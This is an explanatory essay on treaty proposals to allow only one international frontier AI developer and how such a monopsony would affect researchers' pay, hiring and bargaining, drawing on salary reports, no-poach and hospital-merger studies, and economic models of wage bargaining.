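# One legal employer for frontier AI researchers: pay, exit and unsanctioned rivals

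## Proposals for one legal developer and the job market they would replace

Frontier AI development means training or improving the most capable general-purpose AI systems. As of December 2026, competing companies do most of this work and bid against one another for the people who can do it. Under several proposals, member states would agree by treaty to ban frontier development outside one international project. The aim is safety, since a sole developer would have no competitors to race against and could stop when a system looks dangerous. But the treaty would also reduce the number of employers from many to one or a few, and the proposals include only a few sentences about this effect.

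Today, a researcher who trains large language models and has offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can show each company the other two offers, and can try Meta or a start-up if all three disappoint. Under the strictest version of the ban, the same researcher would have only one lawful employer for frontier work. Lawful jobs would remain at universities, in narrower kinds of AI and outside the field, but none would involve training a frontier model. This could affect pay and hiring, the freedom to leave, and the appeal of an illegal employer who offers more.

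"The project" here means the one body that the treaty would allow to do frontier development. No such body exists as of December 2026. Most designs set the legal limit with a compute threshold, and training runs that use more computation than this would be illegal or need permission. Computation is measured in FLOP, or elementary arithmetic operations. A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, including a single employer for a kind of work. An unsanctioned employer is a state, company or group that does frontier development in breach of the ban or beyond its reach.

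### How many lawful employers each design leaves

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be one highly secure facility, and all other advanced AI development would be illegal. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a threshold (the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP) and would restrict exports of AI chips to states that stayed out or cheated. A follow-up paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes that MAGIC hire researchers from around the world and run the only AGI project.

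Staff at the one remaining employer would work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-compete clauses, as well as non-disclosure agreements that could send them to prison if they broke them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect top people to come anyway for the exclusive resources, research, reputation and funding, but they give no pay scale.

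Hausenloy and colleagues would still allow narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, so the jobs that go with them would also stay lawful. Because one central facility might stifle safety research, they also mention a fallback of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The paper doesn't say who would set pay at these laboratories, so it is unclear whether they would amount to several employers or one.

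The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a looser arrangement, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a group of governments created in the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. China could join later. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, and the project would contract the work out to "one or more companies", such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

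The effect on employment depends almost entirely on the words "one or more". If the project picks a single contractor, the researcher with three offers would have only one, though from a private company rather than a treaty body. If it picks all three companies, all three offers could remain, each backed by the project's money. The draft treaty text also contains an exception that the summary of the plan leaves out. Members could still train models above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and if inspectors could verify that the models were not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. A few licensed employers might therefore exist alongside the contractors.

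MacAskill briefly considers recruitment. One reason he gives for the United States to accept partners is that strong researchers who would be unwilling to join a purely national government project might join an international one. He also suggests that one threat other countries could use to pressure the United States to negotiate is a ban on their citizens working for AI projects based there.

A narrower proposal would centralise only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a vast body of text and other data. A single project would do all pre-training, assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks and do any later training those tasks required, but nothing else. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models, build products on them and sell access. A pre-training expert would therefore have one lawful employer, while someone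 who turns raw models into useful assistants would have at least six. The idea grew out of a debate about merging Western efforts, so as it stands Chinese employers would also remain.

A full halt would leave no legal developer of frontier AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit large training runs for everybody and restrict the research that makes AI more capable. Companies such as OpenAI could keep serving their existing models but could do no frontier research, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on such research would fall to between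 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

A single project can also follow a halt. Scher and colleagues list the creation of a globally monitored development project among the conditions that might justify lifting the halt. In that case, the project would hire from a profession that had been out of frontier work for years, possibly decades, rather than hiring people away from OpenAI or Google.

The compute threshold also matters, because it determines which other jobs stay legal. MAGIC and the MIRI draft both suggest 10^24 FLOP. By MIRI's arithmetic, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in mid-2025, would reach that total in two years. That is a small sum for a company, so a ban at that level would also cover firms that aren't frontier developers. MacAskill's threshold of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher, equivalent to running 16,000 H100s for two years. A researcher who left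 the project under his rules could still train a large model elsewhere, while a ban at 10^24 would eliminate most of that work.

### Who is bidding, and what they pay

Far more than three companies now compete for frontier AI researchers. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, May 2026) names OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, along with a growing number of start-ups. A recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy pre-training. The strictest ban would therefore replace about twenty employers with one, although few researchers today could realistically choose among all twenty.

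The most reliable pay figures come from company documents. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) draws on the accounts of a subsidiary with an average of 110 employees. Wages and salaries came to £87.3 million, or about £794,000 each, and share awards added £168 million, roughly two thirds of the total staff cost. The accounts cover everyone on the payroll, and the subsidiary does sales and marketing as well as research, so £2.3 million is not a researcher's salary. US federal filings list occupations separately. Citing Business Insider, dev.ua uses these filings to report base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's researchers, before stock and bonuses.

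Stock is also the larger part of pay at the parent company. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls that average the highest of any technology start-up in history. The figure comes from financial records that the Wall Street Journal analysed, and it covers about 4,000 employees, according to Futurism's *Well Stocked*. That amounts to about $6 billion of stock in a year. A few enormous grants could pull the average well above what a typical employee gets.

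The best-known pay figures are much less reliable. In July 2025, reports spread that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million to staff its new superintelligence laboratory. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) compares the public responses in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said that the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value a company creates. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation. All three could be telling the truth, because a package spread over several years, mostly in stock, can reach $100 million without a signing bonus of that size. The reported package of Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence effort, would fit this pattern, with a base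 salary of $1 million and $100–150 million in stock over five years. But Mealha traces it to alleged leaks, and Wang was not an ordinary recruit, since he came to Meta as the founder of a company in which Meta reportedly bought a 49 percent stake.

Chinese pay figures come mostly from recruiters and staff and are unconfirmed, but they give a better picture of what the ordinary researcher earns. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, published by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the largest group earns 2 to 3 million yuan a year, about $280,000 to $420,000. Each large company has perhaps ten to twenty people above 10 million yuan, and a handful per model team reach 100 million. ChinaTechNews, citing the outlet Tech Planet, reports that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance's model unit, DeepSeek and Moonshot can routinely get packages of 10 million yuan ($1.39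 million) or more. Recruiters say an outside offer now has to reach 20 million yuan to tempt a senior DeepSeek researcher.

Those core specialists include both pre-training and post-training people, and employers pay the two groups in the same range. The pre-training-only design would split this job market, because only the pre-training specialists would lose their choice of competing employers.

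A rival bid also pushed up pay in China late in 2025. One large technology company offered triple salaries to engineers at leading model start-ups, and the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them.

### How often people move

Researchers do move between competing employers. In the summer of 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Soon afterwards Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. The Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists these moves and describes the frontier companies as a single ecosystem that keeps hiring from the same small pool. In China more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies within a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model unit alone,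 about 30 of them for Tencent, but DeepSeek and Moonshot lost few people.

宁 reports counts from the data provider People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, which is high turnover for a company that spent so heavily on recruitment. The same source gives a median tenure of only 0.8 years for researchers, apparently at Anthropic, but that figure reflects hiring rather than departures. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, so for every 100 researchers at the start of the year there were 250 at the end. At least 150 of those 250 had arrived within the year, so the median tenure would be under a year even if nobody had ever quit.

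Researchers change employers only partly for money. They also told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some are in a hurry because they expect automation of their work to weaken their bargaining power.

宁 sees a top offer as partly insurance. The company estimates how much it would lose if a competitor hired the researcher, and bids accordingly. The premium would then reflect competition between companies rather than the researcher's own value, and would shrink when that competition ended. Recruits also bring know-how from their previous companies. Chinese researchers use the word "recipes" for the choices of data, model size and training method that a team learns through experiments costing tens of millions of yuan. Hiring the right person is the quickest way to get a rival's recipe.

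A sole legal developer would have less reason to pay researchers highly. It would have no lawful competitor to keep them from, and if it absorbed the existing teams, it would already have their training recipes. But it would still save a great deal of money by employing people who can rescue a failing training run, and MacAskill's project would fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Published pay figures don't show how much of a given package is due to each of these three reasons, so they are not enough to estimate how far pay would fall.

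### How many researchers there are

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated the number of relevant researchers to judge whether governments could keep track of them. They added up the contributors whom six companies credited for major models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. They rounded the total of 2,708 up to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists and other companies may have relevant staff.

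This method is rough because companies differ in whom they credit and the lists date from different years. OpenAI credited 470 people on GPT-5 and had a workforce of about 4,000 in 2025. Many of the others presumably worked in sales or operations, but surely not all. Meta credited 559 people on Llama 3, yet more research scientists than that left the company in a single year, though many of them may have worked on other things. Given these gaps and Anthropic's growth, 5,000 is probably too low for late 2026. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate if it includes people beyond the technical staff of the frontier companies.

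The inner circle is much smaller, and nobody has counted it properly. Scher and colleagues put the people critical to frontier development in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who in 2025 put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget at "sub-150". Mealha also writes of a few hundred. A Chinese headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 says that about 200 people in China alone can lead large-scale pre-training. That contradicts Luan's figure if both men are applying the same standard, but they probably aren't, since an executive may not trust everyone who can lead a training run with a giant budget.

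Either way, one organisation could employ this many people. A project that hired all 5,000 would be only a quarter larger than OpenAI was in 2025.

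## What monopsony is and how far it would lower pay and hiring

A project that employed everyone who trains frontier models could lower their pay without losing any of them to a rival laboratory. Economists call this monopsony power. The term goes back to Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). For most of the twentieth century, labour economists used it mainly for the company town, where one firm does all the hiring. But Robinson also gave three reasons why employers with many competitors can have some of the same power: other workplaces may be too far away, people may like their employer for reasons besides pay, and they may not know what other jobs are on offer (summarised in Sokolova and Sorensen, *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, 2020).

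Alan Manning, a labour economist, took up this broader idea in *Monopsony in Motion* (2003). In his model, finding and changing jobs is slow and costly, so an employer that cuts pay a little loses only some of its staff. In *Monopsony in labor markets* (2021), Manning reviews the evidence since then and finds that employers have considerable power over pay. OpenAI and Google presumably have some too, since a researcher who likes the team won't leave over a small difference in salary. A ban on rival developers would add the kind of power a company has when it is the only employer in town.

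The less readily people leave when pay falls, the more power their employer has. The usual measure is the labour supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for an employer when its pay changes by 1 percent. If an employer cuts pay by 1 percent, it eventually loses 5 percent of its staff with an elasticity of 5, but only half a percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Economists often estimate the elasticity from how resignations respond to pay, as the NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* explains.

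### Why a sole employer would hire fewer people

Suppose the project pays all its researchers the same. To attract one more, it has to raise its offer slightly and give everyone already on staff the same rise. An extra researcher therefore costs more than that researcher's own pay.

In symbols, let w be pay, L the number of researchers and e the elasticity. The total pay bill is wL, and one more hire adds w + L × (dw/dL) to it, which equals w(1 + 1/e). Hiring stays worthwhile until this cost reaches the marginal product, meaning the value that one more researcher adds for the employer. At that point:

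pay = marginal product × e / (1 + e)

With an elasticity of 9, researchers earn 90 percent of what the last one hired is worth to the employer, and with an elasticity of 1 they earn half. The difference between worth and pay is the markdown. Under perfect competition, an employer offering slightly less than the going rate hires nobody, so the elasticity is infinite and there is no markdown.

An invented example illustrates the possible size of the effect. Suppose frontier research can attract L people if it pays each of them 0.2 + 0.001L million dollars a year. The first researcher would come for about $200,000, and each additional one raises the required salary by $1,000. Suppose also that a researcher's marginal product is 3.2 − 0.0005L million dollars a year. It falls as L grows because additional researchers share the same chips and work on less urgent problems.

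If many companies compete, they bid pay up until it equals the marginal product, which happens at 2,000 researchers earning $2.2 million each. A sole employer stops at 1,200 researchers earning $1.4 million each. Hiring one more would cost it $1.4 million in pay, plus $1.2 million to give the existing 1,200 researchers a $1,000 raise each. The total, $2.6 million, equals the new researcher's marginal product. The elasticity at this point is about 1.17, and the formula gives the same pay of $1.4 million (2.6 × 1.17 / 2.17).

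Pay has fallen by 36 percent and is now 46 percent below the marginal product, a gap called the markdown. The markdown is larger than the fall in pay because a smaller staff makes the last researcher more valuable, which has raised the marginal product from $2.2 million to $2.6 million. An employer operating outside the law could outbid the legal one by up to the size of this gap.

Researchers lose $1,280 million a year in this example and the employer gains $800 million. The $480 million difference is the value of the frontier work that 800 more people would have done, minus the least pay they would have accepted for it. Economists count this as pure waste. Someone who supports the ban because they think frontier research is dangerous might not, since fewer researchers could mean slower and more careful progress.

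If the project could instead pay each person a different amount, it could offer every researcher just enough to come, and hiring one more would not raise everyone else's pay. It would hire 2,000 researchers, as many as under competition. But their average pay would be $1.2 million, even less than the $1.4 million a sole employer would pay if it paid everyone alike, and the project would keep the whole surplus. In practice no employer knows exactly how little each person would accept, though a researcher with no rival offer to show would be in a weak position to argue for more.

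### One employer, a few employers and a secret agreement

Some of the proposals, such as MacAskill's, could leave more than one employer. Economists call a market with a few employers an oligopsony. The table below extends the example to this case, on the assumption that the employers are the same size, don't coordinate, and each decide how many people to hire while taking the others' numbers as given.

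| Employers | Researchers hired | Pay ($ million) | Value of the last researcher ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 2,000 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Twenty | 1,935 | 2.14 | 2.23 |
| Three | 1,636 | 1.84 | 2.38 |
| One, same pay for all | 1,200 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| One, individually set pay | 2,000 | 1.20 (average) | 2.20 |

Going from three employers to one lowers pay by more than going from twenty to three. So a project with three contractors would preserve a good deal of competition if it let them outbid each other for researchers.

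Rival employers can also restrict competition by agreement. From at least 2005 through 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar took part in secret agreements not to recruit each other's staff. Managers told recruiters whom they couldn't approach. When Steve Jobs of Apple complained about a Google recruiter, Google's Eric Schmidt replied that the company would fire the recruiter within the hour. In 2009 a whistleblower prompted a US Department of Justice investigation, and the agreements ended.

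*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) uses the timing of the investigation, which the companies didn't control, to estimate what the agreements cost employees. It compares salaries that people reported on the website Glassdoor at the eight companies and at other technology companies, before and after the agreements collapsed, and finds that the agreements reduced salaries by 5.6 percent. An earlier version, Gibson's *Policy Brief* (2021), names Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco as the most common companies in the comparison group. It also reports that stock bonuses were about 40 percent lower under the agreements, although the data on stock were much less complete. Salaries took until about 2012 to catch up.

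Of the evidence on monopsony, Gibson's data cover the workers most like those in frontier AI. Nearly a third had an advanced degree, and the mean salary was about $93,000 in 2009 dollars, but neither their education nor their pay protected them. The stock figure matters most here because stock made up about two thirds of staff costs at OpenAI's British subsidiary. If salaries there fell by 5.6 percent and stock by 40 percent, total pay would fall by about 28 percent. This is a rough illustration, because stock in a fast-growing private company differs from an annual bonus in Apple shares.

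The agreements also left much competition in place. Anyone at Google could still go to Amazon or Microsoft. Each of the eight companies had only about two agreements on average, so Gibson puts the effect of a single agreement at roughly 2.5 percent of salary. With a sole legal developer, researchers would have no other legal frontier employer to move to, and the effect on pay would probably be larger than any Gibson measured.

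A cartel is also much less stable than a legal monopoly on hiring, because its members can gain by cheating and have to keep it secret. In 2016 the Department of Justice announced that it would prosecute plain no-poaching agreements as crimes. Employees can also sue. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, the eight companies settled for only $435 million, while workers lost at least $3.1 billion, or around $28,000 each over five years. Under a treaty, governments would enforce the restriction. No member could defect by making a better offer, and researchers would presumably have no claim for damages, since the treaty would make the arrangement legal.

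But a treaty would at least be public. Most employees of the eight companies seem not to have known about the agreements, since their ratings of senior management barely changed when the agreements ended. Researchers at the project would know they had only one possible employer and could demand rules on pay before the treaty took effect.

### Whether frontier research is a separate market

The example assumes that a researcher who leaves the project leaves frontier work, and that other jobs are a poor substitute. If applied AI or finance offered nearly the same pay for the same skills, being the only frontier employer would give the project little power over pay.

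Competition lawyers check this kind of assumption with the hypothetical-monopsonist test. They suppose that one employer controls all the jobs in question and cuts pay by a small but lasting amount, often 5 percent. If the cut would be profitable, those jobs form their own market. If so many people would leave for other work that the employer would lose money, the market must also include that other work.

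If researchers earn $1.2 million a year and are worth $1.4 million to their employer, a 5 percent pay cut saves $60,000 on each person who stays and loses $200,000 on each person who leaves. The employer gains as long as fewer than about 23 percent leave. It seems very unlikely that nearly a quarter of pre-training specialists would give up frontier work over $60,000 a year, unless another field already paid almost as much. So frontier research is very likely a separate labor market for them.

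Other staff at a frontier company have more alternatives. An engineer who keeps a cluster of chips running could do similar work for a bank or a cloud provider, and a good programmer has thousands of possible employers. If these people faced the same cut, 23 percent of them might well leave. A higher compute threshold would also widen the market, since more jobs outside the project would be close substitutes.

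Hospital mergers show the same divide between specialised and general skills. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2019) uses wage data that almost all American hospitals must report to the government. It compares wage growth in areas where mergers between 2000 and 2010 reduced the number of competing employers with growth in areas that had no mergers. After the quarter of mergers that increased concentration most, wages over the next four years were 6.3 percent lower for nursing and pharmacy workers than they would otherwise have been, and 4.1 percent lower for skilled staff outside medicine, such as employee benefits administrators. Prager and Schmitt detected no wage loss among cafeteria and laundry workers, who can do the same job in a hotel or a school.

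Smaller mergers had no detectable effect on anyone's wages. Mergers between hospitals in different areas had none either, which suggests that the lack of local competition, rather than merging itself, affected wages. The textbook model predicts a fall in employment, but Prager and Schmitt found none. They therefore think their results better fit Manning's kind of monopsony, in which employers can underpay people who find it hard to move and still hire as many of them.

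The general pattern applies to AI better than the exact percentages do. Pre-training researchers resemble the nurses but would have fewer other employers to turn to. A nurse can move to another city, and a merger usually leaves some competing hospitals nearby, while the ban would apply in every member state. These differences suggest that 6.3 percent is too low for the researchers. Hospital wages also kept rising after the mergers, though more slowly, whereas a frontier employer could reduce total pay quickly by making smaller stock grants.

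### How readily researchers would leave

The formula requires an elasticity, and nobody has estimated one for frontier AI researchers. Sokolova and Sorensen collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies of other workers. Of these, 1,140 come from directly measuring how staff numbers, quits or recruitment respond to pay. Their median is about 1.4, which would mean that workers earn 58 percent of what they are worth to their employer. The other 180 come from the reverse approach, measuring how pay changes with the number of staff, and their median implies a markdown of only 7 percent.

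Neither median is very reliable. Sokolova and Sorensen found strong signs that researchers discard negative elasticities, which make no economic sense but should sometimes turn up by chance. They therefore calculated the elasticity they would expect from a study with recent data, a large sample and no selective reporting. For the most common method, which uses quits, it was between 5.7 and 7.2, which implies a markdown of 12 to 15 percent. This estimate is very uncertain, and one of their calculations gives a range of roughly 1.8 to 12.5 for the elasticity. The reverse method still gave a markdown of only about 4 percent.

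The 12 to 15 percent range does not apply to the project. It describes one employer among many, and Sokolova and Sorensen deliberately left out estimates for whole labour markets. If Google cuts pay, a researcher can move to Anthropic and keep doing the same kind of work, but leaving a sole employer means giving up that work. Fewer people will do that, so the elasticity should be lower and the markdown larger.

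The estimates are more useful for describing today's market. If AI companies already face a labor supply elasticity of about 6, they hire 1,780 researchers in the example and pay them $1.98 million each. A sole employer would then lower pay by 29 percent, to $1.4 million, compared with 36 percent if the market had started out perfectly competitive.

Estimates of elasticity also depend heavily on how long people have had to react. In *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) studied nurses at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, who were paid on a national scale until 1991. A new law then tied their pay to local wages, and roughly two thirds of VA hospitals had to raise it. This was an unusually clean test because the law imposed the change, so the size of each rise had nothing to do with how easily a hospital could find nurses that year.

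Staiger and colleagues followed 1,334 hospitals from 1990 to 1992, including 155 that belonged to the VA. When a VA hospital raised its starting wage for nurses by 10 percent, competing hospitals within 15 miles raised theirs by about 1.8 percent, and those more than 30 miles away by about 0.5 percent. If these hospitals had been paying a going market rate, one neighbour's decision shouldn't have moved their wages like this. Few nurses responded to the new differences in pay, and the estimated elasticity of labour supply to a single hospital was around 0.1.

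The elasticity of 0.1 is probably so low because two years is a short time to change jobs. Taken literally, it would mean that nurses earned 9 percent of what they were worth, which is absurd. An older estimate by Sullivan, which Staiger and colleagues cite, was 1.26 over one year and 3.85 over three. Employers who care about the future have to use a figure closer to the long-run one, because the people they underpay now will leave eventually.

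The short-run and long-run effects of a pay cut could differ especially widely in frontier AI. In the first year or two, most specialists would probably stay, because no other job would use their skills as well. Over ten years, fewer students would choose the field and more of the staff would retire or retrain. A project could therefore underpay for years before it noticed a shortage, and by then it would need years to train replacements.

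A single elasticity may also describe these researchers badly. In *Labor Market Monopsony*, Kline (2025) treats pay as depending on the distribution of workers' outside options. Suppose only 2,000 people have the necessary skills, and each would do frontier work for $0.8 million but no less. Competing companies would still pay $2.2 million. A sole employer would pay $0.8 million and hire all 2,000, so pay would fall by 64 percent and hiring wouldn't fall at all. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the effect on hiring depends on how much researchers differ in what they would accept. Kline likewise points out that a markdown doesn't necessarily indicate inefficiency.

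### What a public employer would do with its power

A treaty body wouldn't seek a profit, so it might not behave like the sole employer in the example. It would still need to decide how many researchers to hire and what to pay them, and governments would probably give it a budget or a staffing target.

With a fixed budget, the project would have to choose between higher pay and more staff. Under competition, the 2,000 researchers in the example cost $4.4 billion a year. If the project had half that amount and hired as many people as it could at equal pay, it would employ about 1,390 at $1.59 million each, or 31 percent fewer people at 28 percent lower pay. Nobody would profit from the lower pay, since the savings would go towards hiring more researchers. With the full $4.4 billion, the project could hire all 2,000 at the competitive pay of $2.2 million each.

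If the governments set a staffing target, pay would depend on how many researchers they wanted. Hiring 2,000 would require paying $2.2 million each, the same as under competition. Hiring 1,000 would require $1.2 million each, less than a profit-seeking monopsonist would pay. Hiring 2,500 would require $2.7 million each, more than the companies would have paid, because the project would have to recruit people who find frontier work less attractive.

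VA hospitals, for example, are non-profit and faced both kinds of constraint. The central office allotted each unit a fixed number of nursing posts, and budgets limited how far a hospital could depart from the national pay scale. In 1990, the VA's starting rate in Milwaukee, where wages were fairly low, was $11.65 an hour, slightly above the $11.20 that other hospitals paid. In San Francisco it was $14.00, while other hospitals paid $16.30. This could happen without anyone intending to exploit San Francisco's nurses, because the national pay scale was too low for an expensive city.

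The VA noticed the problem because nurses left for other hospitals and its posts stayed vacant. Congress then changed the law and gave the VA's hospitals extra money for higher wages. A sole AI developer would see weaker signs of underpayment, because its researchers couldn't take the same job elsewhere. Some posts might stay vacant, but governments would have no market wage to compare with the project's pay.

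Other institutions could limit the project's power to lower pay. Sokolova and Sorensen stress that their estimates measure how far employers could push pay down, which may be further than they actually do. Union contracts, minimum wages and ideas about fairness can keep them from going that far, which might explain why the reverse method finds such small markdowns. Prager and Schmitt found that wage growth slowed less after hospital mergers where unions were strong. A guaranteed rate of pay could also increase hiring. If the project had to pay everyone $2.2 million, hiring another researcher would no longer require raising everyone else's pay, and a profit-seeking employer would hire 2,000 people again.

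Governments would also decide how much frontier research they wanted, and the project would have no competitors to keep researchers away from. Suppose this lowered the value of every researcher to the employer by $1 million. Even with full competition, employers in the example would then hire 1,333 researchers at $1.53 million each. A sole employer would hire 800 at $1 million. More than half of the fall in pay from $2.2 million to $1 million would come from lower demand, and the rest from monopsony. Larger training runs could offset some of the lost demand.

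## How losing rival offers changes a researcher's bargaining position

The market model treats researchers as a group, but top AI researchers negotiate individually, and the best argument most of them have for a raise is an offer from another laboratory. A ban on frontier work outside the project would eliminate those offers without changing anyone's skills. Several economic models of pay bargaining allow a rough estimate of how much such an offer is worth.

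### What counts as an outside option

An outside option is the best alternative a person would have if talks with an employer failed. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the job a worker would expect to get if the current one disappeared. For a pre-training specialist at OpenAI today, that is probably a similar job at Anthropic or Google. Under the ban, it might be a job in applied AI, such as building products on existing models.

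The reservation wage is the lowest pay at which someone would take or keep a particular job, and it can differ from what their outside option pays. Suppose two researchers have the same outside option, an applied job that pays $1 million a year. One would give up $200,000 a year to work on frontier models, so her reservation wage at the project is $800,000. The other hates the project's secrecy and background checks and might accept no less than $1.3 million. The project could therefore pay the first researcher less. The examples below ignore such preferences, so the reservation wage equals the pay of the outside option.

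Some jobs are alternatives only in theory. *Outside Options in the Labor Market* (Caldwell and Danieli, 2022) gives the example of a trained surgeon, who could work as a plumber. Since surgeons never do, plumbing jobs add nothing to a surgeon's options in the paper's measure. A threat to leave can also be empty because carrying it out would cost too much. If a researcher earning $4 million threatens to leave for the $1 million applied job, the employer can see that the researcher would lose $3 million. Bargaining theories differ on whether the applied job affects pay in that case.

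### Two theories of the bargain

Economists usually start from the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let p be the researcher's value to the employer and b the outside option. Any pay between b and p leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they have p − b to divide. The researcher gets a share s of it:

pay = b + s(p − b)

The weighted Nash bargaining solution is the pay that maximises (pay − b)^s × (p − pay)^(1−s), where pay − b is the researcher's gain from a deal and p − pay is the employer's. The researcher's share of the combined gain, s, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects bargaining strength, which depends on things like how long each side can hold out.

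Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to one laboratory and $8 million to a rival, and could earn $1 million in applied AI. The laboratory pays the researcher the value of their best outside option plus 30 percent of the gap between that option and their value to the laboratory. While the rival exists, the outside option is $8 million, because the rival would bid up to that amount, and pay is 8 + 0.3 × 2, or $8.6 million. If a ban closes the rival, the outside option falls to $1 million and pay falls to 1 + 0.3 × 9, or $3.7 million. The researcher loses 57 percent of their pay, although their work is worth as much to the laboratory as before.

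Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that the conventional bargaining formula treats outside options naively. They analysed the bargaining as a game of strategy and concluded that an alternative matters only if the person would leave for it. Otherwise the two sides divide the full value of the work as if the alternative didn't exist. Economists call this the outside option principle. It predicted the results of their experiment better than the conventional formula did.

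Under the principle, pay is the larger of sp and b. The researcher in the example would earn $8 million with the rival, because $8 million is more than 0.3 × $10 million, and $3 million without it. This 63 percent fall is close to the Nash result.

The two theories differ much more about the applied job. If its pay doubled to $2 million, pay at the project would rise from $3.7 million to $4.4 million under the Nash formula. Under the principle, pay at the project would stay at $3 million until the applied job offered more than that. A government that tried to strengthen researchers' position by improving their other legal jobs could therefore spend a lot without raising pay at the project.

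The outside option principle also has theoretical problems. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study one seller and two buyers who value the good at 10 and 8. With equal bargaining strength, the principle predicts a price of 8. But they show that if both sides are patient and can use more complicated strategies, any price from 5 to 10 is possible.

### Employers that match offers

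Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin's 2002 model fits star researchers better. In it, an employed worker occasionally receives an outside offer, and the two employers bid against each other until one drops out. The worker has no bargaining power apart from this auction, so s is 0. If we ignore possible later offers, the researcher in the example would earn $8 million with the rival and $1 million without it.

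*Wage Bargaining with On-the-Job Search* (Cahuc, Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2006) combines the auction with a Nash bargain. The losing employer's highest bid becomes the worker's outside option, and the worker also gets a share of the remaining value. This is the reasoning behind the $8.6 million above. Something similar happened in China in 2025, when model start-ups raised engineers' pay because a large company was offering triple salaries.

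Cahuc and colleagues also criticise most earlier work for ignoring competition between employers and attributing everything workers gain to their bargaining power. An economist could easily make the same mistake about AI researchers. If they knew that the researcher earned $8.6 million, was worth $10 million and could earn $1 million in applied AI, but overlooked the rival, they would calculate a share of 84 percent and predict that a ban on rivals would leave pay unchanged. The true share is 30 percent, and the rest of the researcher's gain comes from the rival's bid. In French data, Cahuc and colleagues found that competition between firms matters a lot for wages. Today's high pay is therefore poor evidence that researchers could negotiate well with a single employer.

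### Who would lose most

In the Nash version with offer matching, the researcher's loss from a ban is (1 − s) × (the rival's highest bid − b). The researcher's value to the current employer cancels out. The table holds that value at $10 million and the researcher's value to the rival at $8 million, and varies s and b.

| Researcher's share (s) | Best other legal job ($ million) | Pay with rival ($ million) | Pay without rival ($ million) | Fall |
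|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 7% |

The people who lose most are those whom rivals wanted badly and whose skills are worth little elsewhere. Many others at the same laboratory would lose much less. With a share of 0.3, an engineer worth $1.2 million to the laboratory, $1.1 million to the rival and $1 million to a bank would see pay fall by 6 percent, from $1.13 million to $1.06 million. A specialist in one laboratory's in-house software might be worth $10 million there but only $2 million to a rival. Because the rival was never a strong bidder, losing its offer would reduce the specialist's pay only from $4.4 million to $3.7 million.

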